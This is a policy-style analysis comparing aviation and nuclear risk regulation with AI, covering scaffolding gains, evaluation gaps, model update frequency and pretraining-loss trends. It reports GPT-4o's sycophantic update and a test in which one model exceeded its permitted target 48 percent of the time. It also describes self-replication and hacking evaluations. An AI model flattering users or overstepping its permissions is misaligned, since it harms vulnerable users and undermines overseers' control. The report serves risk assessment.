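Every year, a group of states compares the estimated collision risk over the North Atlantic with a fixed target. The *2015 Annual Safety Report* (2016) from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, gives a target of 5 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour for collisions caused by a loss of vertical separation. The estimate for 2015 was 16.4 × 10⁻⁹, more than three times the target. The estimate had exceeded the target every year since 2007 and had peaked at 27.2 × 10⁻⁹ in 2009.

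Traffic continued while the states worked on the cause. They set a goal of no more than 85 large height deviations a year by 2018, compared with 100 in 2015. Pilots were also flying slightly to one side of their assigned track, which made an aircraft at the wrong height less likely to collide with another. Without this practice, the 2015 estimate would have been 77.4 × 10⁻⁹.

The estimates were unstable. In 2014, one flight left its filed route and did not contact air traffic control, which raised that year's figure from below 11.5 to 15.9 × 10⁻⁹. Flight data from a wider area would have reduced the 2015 figure to 11.4 × 10⁻⁹, still more than twice the target. Uncertainty may explain why the states did not treat each result as a reason to stop flights, but it can't explain nine years of results above the limit.

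Collisions from a loss of lateral separation had a separate target of 20 × 10⁻⁹, and their estimated risk in 2015 was zero. The lateral and vertical targets add up to 25 × 10⁻⁹, so a regulator could have reapportioned some of the unused lateral allowance to vertical risk and declared both within limits. This trade is legitimate if the regulator cares only about the total. But it would not have made any flight safer, and it would have removed the pressure to fix a known fault.

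### Changes at nuclear power plants

Nuclear plant owners replace equipment, revise test schedules and change operating procedures over several decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), better known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, covers changes that need the NRC's approval. The owner may support an application with a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that estimates how often different accidents would occur. One of its main results is the core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year that would severely damage the reactor's fuel.

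The NRC's response depends on how much the change would raise that frequency:

| Increase per reactor-year | NRC's approach |
|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁶ | Considers the change, even without a calculated total |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Considers it only if the total is reasonably shown to be below 10⁻⁴ |
| Above 10⁻⁵ | Does not normally consider it |

A second set of limits, each ten times lower, applies to large early releases of radioactivity. The change must meet both sets of limits, preserve sufficient safety margins and several layers of protection, and include a plan to monitor its effects. The boundaries are deliberately imprecise, and the review is more intensive the closer a result is to a boundary.

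Small increases can still add up. Suppose a plant starts with a core damage frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and each change adds 9 × 10⁻⁷. Every change is below 10⁻⁶, but the 56th would take the plant past 10⁻⁴. The NRC therefore expects the risk model to include the effects of earlier changes, and the guide provides for tracking cumulative changes. If the total appears to be well above 10⁻⁴, the owner should look for ways to reduce it. An AI developer that limits only the increase in risk over its previous model has no equivalent measure of total risk.

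The NRC considered that it could, in theory, let plants increase their risk until they provided only the minimum protection required by law. It chose to allow only small increases because risk estimates are uncertain and new safety issues keep appearing, even in a mature industry. Estimates for different hazards are also hard to combine. Analysts may model fires cautiously and equipment failures more realistically, and the combined figure can then mislead readers about which hazard matters most.

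### Keeping the risk model current

A limit on increases is of little use if the risk model is years out of date. *Maintenance of records, making of reports*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), currently requires owners with a combined license, the newer kind that covers both construction and operation, to upgrade their risk model every four years until the plant closes. Each upgrade must cover the initiating events (accident causes) and operating modes in the standards that the NRC had endorsed a year earlier. The list of risk sources can therefore grow during the plant's life, which a fixed apportionment does not allow for. An owner who applies to renew the license must extend the model to all initiating events and operating modes.

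All power reactor owners must also update the plant's safety analysis report at least every 24 months while the plant operates. Each update includes changes the owner made without asking the NRC. A separate rule allows such a change if, among other conditions, it causes no more than a "minimal increase" in the likelihood of accidents or malfunctions.

The NRC may soon give the risk models more weight. Its proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would let owners use numerical risk results to show that an increase is minimal. It would also let them change some methods of analysis without NRC review if they have an acceptable program for testing their models. NRC chairman Ho Nieh said in the agency's announcement that the proposal removes "rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism" (NRC, 2026). The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC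 Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) lists publication on July 16, 2026 and a final rule in February 2027.

The proposal could speed up harmless changes, and a good risk model may be a better guide than an engineer's judgment of which changes are minimal. But the owner would have more control over both the change and the calculation that justifies it, and an error in the model could affect many decisions before the next upgrade.

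### Conditions that make these methods work

These industries can review risk at long intervals because it usually changes slowly. At 3.6 percent a year, air traffic takes almost 20 years to double, and a tenfold safety margin would absorb that growth for about 65 years. Exposure growing at that rate would rise by 15 percent over the four years between upgrades of a nuclear risk model. If risk doubled every six months, as in the earlier AI illustration, it would grow 256-fold in those four years.

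Regulators also hear about most important changes before they take effect. An airplane manufacturer applies for approval, and a reactor owner applies to amend the license. US regulators even approve some changes to medical AI before the maker knows exactly what they will be. The 737 MAX shows how much the quality of the notice matters. The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but the people responsible for certifying it did not know how powerful it had become.

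Aviation and nuclear power have comparatively good exposure figures. Reactor-years are easy to count, and the North Atlantic group knew that about 717,000 flights had crossed its airspace in 2015. Even so, the EUROCONTROL draft on navigation targets identifies exposure data as the most severe limit on which accident records can be used. An AI regulator would need comparable counts from developers, broken down by type of use, before it could adjust a permitted rate as the Europeans did.

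Finally, someone must have the power to refuse a change. The FAA can withhold a certificate, and the NRC will not normally consider a change that adds more than 10⁻⁵ to the core damage frequency. Both powers are easier to use before a change is made. Once a system is in service, refusing means grounding a fleet or closing an ocean route, and regulators have been much slower to do that.

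## Experiments on how much a released model gains from scaffolding and better elicitation

An airplane manufacturer has to ask for approval before changing a design, but a released language model can gain abilities without any change to its weights, and often nobody has to ask. Whether such gains are large enough to break a risk share is partly an experimental question. To answer it, researchers keep the model fixed, or nearly fixed, and vary its scaffold, the number of attempts it gets or the number of tokens it may use. (Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes.)

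### The compute-equivalent gain

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, December 2023) was an early attempt to compare these gains. It reviewed published experiments on five kinds of enhancement: teaching a model to use tools, changing its prompts, putting it in a scaffold, having it produce several solutions and choosing among them, and fine-tuning it on better data.

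Each experiment used its own benchmarks, and ten points on a math test may be worth more or less than ten points on a coding test. As a common unit, Davidson and colleagues estimated how much more computing a developer would have had to spend on training to get the same improvement. They call this ratio the compute-equivalent gain (CEG):

CEG = C′ ÷ C

C is the compute used to train the original model. C′ is the compute it would take to train a model that scores as well without the enhancement as the original does with it.

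Their calculation for Toolformer, a small language model that its makers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools, goes as follows:

1. The model underneath Toolformer, GPT-J, took about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations to train. This is C.
2. The fine-tuning ran for 2,000 steps, each with 128 text sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 262 million tokens in all. Training takes about six operations per token for each of the model's 6 billion parameters, which comes to roughly 10¹⁹ operations. The enhancement therefore cost about 0.1 percent of the original training.
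3. Toolformer outperformed GPT-3, a much larger model without the tools, on tests of factual knowledge, math and questions about dates. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations to train, which serves as C′.
4. Dividing 3.1 × 10²³ by 1.5 × 10²² gives about 20. Toolformer did better than GPT-3, so the CEG on these tests is more than 20.

On another set of question-answering tests, the same method gave a CEG of more than 7. On translation, Toolformer showed no significant gain, although one of its tools was a translator.

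The third step is the weakest because GPT-J and GPT-3 are different models, so part of the factor of 20 may reflect how their developers trained them. Ideally, C′ would come from a model of the same family that was trained as efficiently as possible. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and don't have high confidence in any single estimate, but they consider the estimates informative taken together. The table gives one example of each kind.

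| Enhancement | Example | CEG | One-time cost, compared with training | Cost per use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | Over 20 on three kinds of test | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Prompts that make the model reason step by step | About 9 on two math tests | None | Up to 10 times |
| Scaffolding | An agent that explores and tests alternative solutions | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
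| Solution choice | A second model picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a math test | 0.05% | About 200 times |
| Data | Fine-tuning on coding puzzles that the model wrote and solved | Over 22 on a coding test | 0.04% | Unchanged |

Epoch AI, a research group that took part in the study, compares the gains to those from using 5 to 20 times more training compute, at less than 1 percent of the cost. The cost matters as much as the gain for a risk share, because many organizations that can't afford to train a frontier model can afford a thousandth of that amount. The developer that holds the share therefore doesn't control who enhances the model.

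The CEG is undefined for a task that the bare model cannot do at all. In one case in the review, researchers connected several instances of GPT-4 to the web, equipment manuals and a liquid-handling robot. The system planned and ran chemical experiments and synthesized several substances. More training alone would not have given GPT-4 access to a robot, so C′ cannot be calculated. The enhancement also adds a new route to harm that has no share in a fixed apportionment of risk.

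### Larger token budgets

The models in the 2023 review are now old, and most of its comparisons are between different models. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. They gave each model far more tokens than testers usually allow and recorded how its score rose as it used them.

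The main experiment covered six models, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026. All six used the same simple scaffold. The researchers added hacking results that the institute had already collected from an overlapping set of ten models.

| Benchmark | Subject | Tasks | Token limit per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Work at a computer's command line | 86 | 10 million |
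| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 100 | 30 million |
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 12 | 10 million |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 100 | 10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge in many fields | 100 | 5 million |
| Capture the flag | Separate hacking problems | 71 | 50 million |
| The Last Ones | A simulated network attack in 32 steps | 1 | 100 million |

These limits are ten to a thousand times the usual ones. For example, testers typically allow about 64,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, and five million is about 78 times that. When a model's working memory filled up, the scaffold replaced the older text with a summary. The model could also submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half of the main experiment's runs, it received feedback after each submission on whether the answer was right. Each model made five attempts at every task under each condition,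 for a total of nearly 24,000 attempts, excluding the hacking tests.

Larger budgets substantially improved scores on the hacking tests, FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and TerminalBench, with weaker gains elsewhere. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and did so more reliably. A test with a small, fixed budget may therefore understate the abilities of newer models more than those of older ones. An assessor who repeats the same small-budget test every year could conclude that a developer is still within its risk share because the test misses a growing part of what the developer's models can do.

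McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a model's token budget among several separate attempts helped least on tasks where the model works in a lasting environment, such as a computer whose files it can change. Splitting helped most on medical questions and Humanity's Last Exam, which have no such environment. Two testers with equal budgets could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model if they split them differently.

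Some of the samples are small. The study used only twelve mathematics problems, so solving one more adds about eight percentage points, and it tested only one network attack scenario. In all the hacking runs, the model was told when it had succeeded. This is fairly realistic, since an attacker can often see whether an intrusion worked, but the results may not carry over to laboratory work, where feedback can take days. McFadyen and colleagues chose simple techniques to establish a lower bound on the gains, and a determined user could build a better scaffold for one particular task.

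### More attempts and more training at hacking

Cyber results are also available for a much smaller model with openly available weights. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) compares the original Qwen3-14B with a version fine-tuned for hacking, on a set of capture-the-flag problems from New York University:

| Version | Solved with one attempt | Solved within two attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0% | 3.0% |
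| Fine-tuned | 7.7% | 9.6% |

Fine-tuning raised the single-attempt score almost fourfold, far more than a second attempt did for either version. Because fine-tuning changes the weights, the second row is strictly speaking a new model version. But it didn't require training from scratch, and anyone who can download the weights can try the same thing.

A second attempt raised the fine-tuned model's solve rate only from 7.7 to 9.6 percent. If the model had a 7.7 percent chance on every problem and its attempts were independent, two attempts would solve 14.8 percent (1 − 0.923²). The actual gain was smaller because the model solves some problems repeatedly and others hardly ever. Its gains also shrank as the number of attempts approached five. An assessor who multiplies the chance of success per attempt by the number of attempts, as the simple exposure formula does, would therefore overestimate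 how many different targets repeated attempts can break into.

### ARC-AGI-3 with two test setups

The largest gaps in recent results come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple two-dimensional games without instructions. The player must work out the rules and the goal, and the score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. The organization ARC Prize runs the benchmark and supplies a standard harness (another word for a scaffold).

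In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had an official score of 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3, although it had already solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see a record of its moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. When the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part.

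OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, which summarizes old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. Both settings were already standard in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. That makes sense for ranking models, but the lower score was misleading for risk assessors, who need to know what the model can do in the products people use.

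ARC Prize has since added a second setup, the Provider Adapter. It tested GPT-6 Astra with both in September, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists the scores by reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
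| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter and reasoning effort set to none, Astra still scored far higher than it did with the standard harness at maximum effort.

*Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes ARC Prize's announcement that in November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with the adapter and 70.3 percent with the standard harness. With the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes down from one request to the next. The adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning, and compacts long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize used a third harness to test separately the effect of letting Astra write and run its own programs.

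On this benchmark, changing the harness mattered more than changing the model version. Switching to the adapter raised GPT-6 Astra's best score by 37 points. With the standard harness, GPT-6.2 Astra scored less than 8 points higher than GPT-6 Astra. Both versions score almost 100 percent with the adapter, so comparing them that way would not be useful. A policy that requires a new assessment for every new set of weights, but not for a new harness, would have applied only to the smaller of these two changes.

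Comparing scores from different setups can also make progress look faster than it was. ARC Prize's results table lists 7.78 percent for GPT-5.6 in July and 99.95 percent for GPT-6 in September, but has no column for the harness. If the standard harness stayed the same between those dates, the new model accounts for about 55 points of the 92-point increase and the adapter for the other 37.

Outsiders can also build harnesses. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 percent with it, compared with an official score of 30.16 percent. Strands Agents was reporting on its own product, and the two scores are comparable only if both runs used the same games.

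### Later gains and missed abilities

A model's score can rise after release for two reasons. In a true later gain, users obtain an ability that nobody could have brought out on the day of the assessment, because the necessary tool or technique did not exist yet. In under-elicitation, the model already had the ability, but the assessor failed to bring it out. In practice, a rise counts as under-elicitation if a competent assessor could have reached the higher score that day with the methods and money available.

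Toolformer fine-tuned GPT-J, a 2021 model, with a method from 2023, so no assessor could have used that method when GPT-J came out. GPT-5.6 Sol's low score, by contrast, was due to under-elicitation, since OpenAI's own products already used the two missing settings.

When a model is poorly elicited at first, fixing the elicitation can easily be mistaken for progress. In November 2026, researchers had GPT-6 Astra edit 0.016 percent of the weights in a small open model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. Qwen's score on 500 competition math problems rose from 7.9 to 48.1 percent, but the edit mainly repaired a fault that a different setting would have avoided. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) explains that the original model had been running in a long-reasoning mode, in which it repeated itself until it ran out of tokens on 93 percent of the problems. With that mode off, which is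 the default, the unedited model scores between 44 and 52 percent.

Large token budgets fall between the two categories. Anyone who can pay for them can use the ability from the first day, and more people can use it as prices fall. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the whole curve. The expensive end indicates what a well-funded attacker could do now, and the cheap end indicates what people with few resources could do.

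Both kinds of gain can push a system's risk above its fixed share, but at different times. If testing missed an ability, the risk estimate was too low from the start and part of the safety margin never existed. Later gains reduce the margin month by month. Better testing beforehand can reveal missed abilities, but it cannot slow later gains.

Most of these experiments compare setups available at about the same time, so they are good evidence that assessors can miss a great deal but weaker evidence about later gains. They indicate how much a model could improve, but not how soon users will find the improvements. A tester could measure that by keeping an old model version and running it every few months with the best scaffold then available.

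Davidson and colleagues propose a "safety buffer" against future enhancements, in which protective measures begin at a lower capability level than the one currently considered dangerous. A buffer would also help with abilities that testers missed. Its size is hard to choose because a CEG of 20 means that an enhancement improves performance as much as 20 times more training compute would, and nobody has a reliable way to convert that into a probability of harm.

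### Where extra elicitation adds little

A tool or technique that helps greatly with one task may do nothing for another. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that more computing at the time of use does not guarantee gains, which depend on the task and on how the system searches for and checks answers. Astra's weight editing had much less effect on Gemma 3 270M, a Google model that rarely repeats itself, raising its math score from 6.8 to at most 7.7 percent.

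Multiplying the separate gains of several enhancements would give an unreliable forecast of their combined effect. Davidson and colleagues, for example, describe six successive improvements to AlphaCode, a system for programming contests. Together, these raised the share of problems solved by a one-billion-parameter model from 6.7 to 12.2 percent, but three of the six steps lowered the score slightly.

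Some scaffolds also become less useful as models improve. Davidson and colleagues calculated a smaller gain from step-by-step prompting, using more recent models and different tests, than the original experiments had found. OpenAI now trains its models to reason privately before they answer, so part of the old technique is already in the weights. The ARC-AGI-3 results may show a similar trend, since the adapter added 37 points to GPT-6 Astra's score but only 30 to GPT-6.2 Astra's. However, GPT-6.2 Astra could hardly have gained more, because scores cannot exceed 100 percent.

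Newer models, by contrast, make better use of larger token budgets, so it would be unsafe to assume that elicitation gains will fade on their own. The total gain from good elicitation may stay large even if a particular prompt or scaffold becomes obsolete.

At any given time, scaffolding cannot always make up for what a model lacks. In a 2023 experiment that the Davidson review describes, Kinniment and colleagues put language models into four agent designs and tested them on tasks a model would need to do to copy itself and survive on its own. The agents could generally do the easiest tasks, such as searching a computer's files for a password, but none completed the harder ones, such as creating a Bitcoin wallet. The result is old and a poor guide to current models.

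### From scores to risk

Even a large, well-measured gain in score may be weak evidence of increased harm. Getting better at puzzle games, for example, does not make a model dangerous. Hacking tests are closer to a real threat, but they usually lack an active defender and a victim who suffers a loss. The laboratory trial with 153 novices suggested that the link between scores and harm is uncertain in biology too.

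Assessors can also underestimate the gain from a better scaffold. The institute's simulated attack has 32 steps. If, for simplicity, each step in an attack of that length succeeds independently 90 percent of the time and the attacker cannot retry, the whole attack succeeds 3.4 percent of the time. A scaffold that raises each step to 95 percent would raise the whole attack to 19 percent. An assessor who looks only at single steps would see a gain of five percentage points, while the chance of a complete attack would have grown more than fivefold.

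Harm also depends on what a model tends to do with its abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test in which models faced difficult or impossible tasks and could go beyond the target they had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its usual safeguards, did so 48 percent of the time, while the more capable GPT-6 Astra never did. Mowshowitz, by contrast, worries about GPT-6.2 Astra because he finds it highly intelligent but poor at judging what users want. These comparisons are between model versions, so they do not isolate the effect of a scaffold, but they show that an assessor who retests only abilities after a change could misjudge even whether the risk rose or fell.

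A new scaffold can also change exposure by making each run cheaper or more expensive. At maximum effort, the ARC-AGI-3 run with GPT-6 Astra cost about $26,000 with the standard harness and $17,000 with the adapter, so the same money would pay for about one and a half times as many runs. If users respond by running more tasks, the probability of harm per task and the number of tasks could both rise. By contrast, the programming agent in the 2023 review raised the score but made each use about 80 times as expensive, which would limit how often most people could run it.

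## Records of how often deployed models change and how well change was forecast

The scaffold experiments held the model fixed, but developers also replace the model, sometimes without changing its name. Model release dates indicate how soon a risk estimate can become outdated. The accuracy of old forecasts indicates whether a regulator could have allowed for the changes when it set the risk shares.

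### How often new versions appear

OpenAI released at least eight main models between August 2025 and November 2026:

| Model | Release |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | By June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By July 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | By September 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | By November 2026 |

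The first four dates come from Zero Shot Press' *The Model Avalanche*. The date for GPT-5.5 comes from Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which discussed the model on June 11. The next two dates come from ARC Prize's tests. Overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that OpenAI had listed GPT-6.2 Astra on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, by November 18.

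The average interval is a little over two months, and the median is about two. The numbering suggests there was also a GPT-5.4, so the true interval is probably slightly shorter.

Anthropic was faster still in early 2026, with five models in about four months. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, dates Claude Opus 4.6 to February and Claude Mythos Preview to April 7. Mythos 5 followed on June 9. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 also came out in this period.

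At its recent pace, OpenAI would release about 24 models in the four years between upgrades of a nuclear risk model. A count of releases mainly indicates how long an assessed model remains its developer's newest. It does not measure risk, because it counts a specialized coding model the same as a new generation, and some releases make a product safer.

### Changes under an unchanged name

Developers also change models without renaming them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after its launch in May 2024. That is about one every ten weeks, nearly as often as OpenAI now releases new models. The updates often combined many smaller changes, and each involved new post-training, which adjusts a model after its initial training on a large body of text. Each update therefore produced a new model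 version, although ChatGPT users still saw the name GPT-4o.

Outside assessors can confuse versions too. Epoch AI found that testers had published results for two versions of Mythos Preview, an early internal one and a much stronger one that Anthropic gave to selected organizations in April. Some commentators had concluded from the early version's results that Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than GPT-5.5.

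Dated snapshots are a partial remedy. The developer keeps an unchanged copy of the weights under a dated name, so a customer can go on using the assessed version. But the instructions, memory and tools around the weights can still change, and snapshots don't help people whose app always runs the latest version.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on April 24 and 25, 2025. It did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

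The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. It involved reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score the model's responses and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to its early assessment, each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal. That signal had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests.

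The update went through four kinds of checks:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Math, coding, chat, personality and usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Did not block the launch |
| Expert spot checks | How the model felt in conversation | Some testers found it slightly "off" |
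| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

None of the launch checks specifically measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. The A/B test was also partly circular because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had trained the model partly on ratings of that kind, so the model would tend to score well on them. OpenAI launched the model because the test results were good, despite the testers' unease.

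Once deployed, the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a case from Bloomberg in which ChatGPT praised hunger to a user pretending to have an eating disorder.

Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The update had been in general use for about four days.

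OpenAI first explained that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, as quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). In a fuller account on May 2, the company promised to test for sycophancy before launches, to let behavior problems block a launch even when metrics look good, and to announce subtle updates as well.

OpenAI also acknowledged that many more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. Sycophancy can do more damage in such a conversation than in one about a spreadsheet, so it had become more dangerous even before the update made it more common. A risk share based on how people used ChatGPT in 2024 would have missed both the change in use and the effect of the update.

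This is a single incident, described by the company responsible, and there is no sign that it affected the risk of a catastrophe. But it is good evidence that an update its developer considered minor can change behavior in a way that several kinds of tests fail to catch. The rollback, which was also an update, made the product safer.

### A sudden break in pretraining loss

Frequent changes would matter less if regulators could forecast their effects. In its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR tried to allow for future change by aggressively extrapolating its time-horizon measure, the length of the tasks that models can complete, six months ahead. It concluded that further development would pose low risk from the threats it studied if trends held, but it could not rule out a significant break in those trends, for example from an algorithmic breakthrough.

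A different measure did break within those six months. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, also known as log-perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text before any post-training. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist and wants developers to use the measure in shared safety standards. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation, which in symbols is

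L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here N is the number of tokens in the test text, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower L means better prediction. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. At these losses, the models gave the correct token a typical probability (geometric mean) of about 37, 40 and 47 percent, respectively.

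*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, uses OpenAI's measurements of loss for 13 models. OpenAI tested them all on the same text, which was taken from its own code and kept out of training. METR fitted two straight lines to the results and estimated from the data where they met. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, or 7.1 times as fast.

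This error would have been very large for a schedule of risk shares tied to loss. The loss falls as much in nine months at the new rate as in 5.3 years at the old one. overfeed.news reports that OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities once the loss is between 0.68 and 0.7. Falling from 0.76 to 0.7 would take almost three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one.

The factor of seven is less certain than the break itself. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, gives METR's range as roughly four to ten, depending on how analysts fit the trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI had little text available for the test. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the figures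 may not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact, which Mowshowitz thinks is possible but unlikely.

The break may also have an ordinary explanation. The pseudonymous forum user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied the research accumulated in that time all at once. The break coincides with a model that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described in similar terms. If gw is right, the fast decline may not last. But a regulator would have found a backlog of research no easier to plan for than a lasting acceleration, because outsiders could not know when OpenAI would clear it.

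A more serious limitation is that loss reflects only part of a model's capability. Mowshowitz points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, likewise notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, and the two companies measured loss on different text.

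Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much growth in capability is not reflected in loss. He compared open-weight reasoning models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, with the loss of their base models. Scores at a fixed loss rose 52 percent as fast as the best open-weight scores, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov is unsure whether this also holds for the leading closed models. If it does, a schedule that forecast loss perfectly would still miss about half of the growth in capability.

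Other measures show trend breaks at other times. Epoch AI found that its index began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024, and that METR's time-horizon measure sped up by 40 percent that October. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), three of four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models. Yet neither Epoch's index nor a similar one from METR shows a break in early 2026 like the one in loss. METR researchers suggest, as a possible explanation, that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, so benchmark scores can rise while loss hardly changes, and vice versa.

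A regulator's schedule would therefore have failed in 2024 or in 2026, depending on which measure it used. Even a correct forecast of a model's loss would not have predicted how dangerous the model would be. Mowshowitz quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

### Hacking ability ahead of schedule

Hacking skill is closer to actual harm. In its June 2026 review, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and fitted a straight line to progress since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. In April it reached a score that the trend would have reached around November. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

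If risk had followed the same trend, Mythos Preview would have used up seven months of any safety margin on the day it appeared. If risk doubles every six months, seven months of growth multiplies it by about 2.2, and the interval corresponds to factors from 1.4 to 4.5. However, Anthropic restricted access to a small number of organizations, so most attackers did not yet have the ability, and exposure was much lower than it would have been after a normal release.

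The index mostly measures how well a model can write code that uses known flaws to crash or take over a program. Epoch combined results that developers and testers had obtained under different rules. For example, some benchmarks count only the first attempt, and others allow eight or more. The best models also scored close to the maximum on several older benchmarks, which hid differences between them. Still, the UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* supports the main finding. It reports significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack on one of the institute's simulated networks in three of ten attempts, and no other model had ever completed it.

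The evidence on finding new flaws is much weaker. Across 21 organizations, the number of recorded high-severity and critical flaws was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in credits for the search, so part of the rise may reflect spending rather than the model's skill. Earlier models might also have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily audited software library, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch concluded that the model's clearest advantages in finding flaws were a lower rate of false alarms and better judgment of which flaws mattered.

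Exploit scores kept rising after the review. Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 78.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In June, Epoch still listed ExploitBench among the tests that could separate the best models, but by September the test could not measure further gains. On ExploitGym, a harder set, the score rose from 30.3 to 42.4 percent.

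OpenAI also calls GPT-6 Astra the best-aligned model in the world, which fits its better result in the company's permissions test. The release may therefore have increased the risk from malicious users while reducing the risk from the model's own misbehavior. Benchmark trends cannot show which effect was larger.

### How forecasters did

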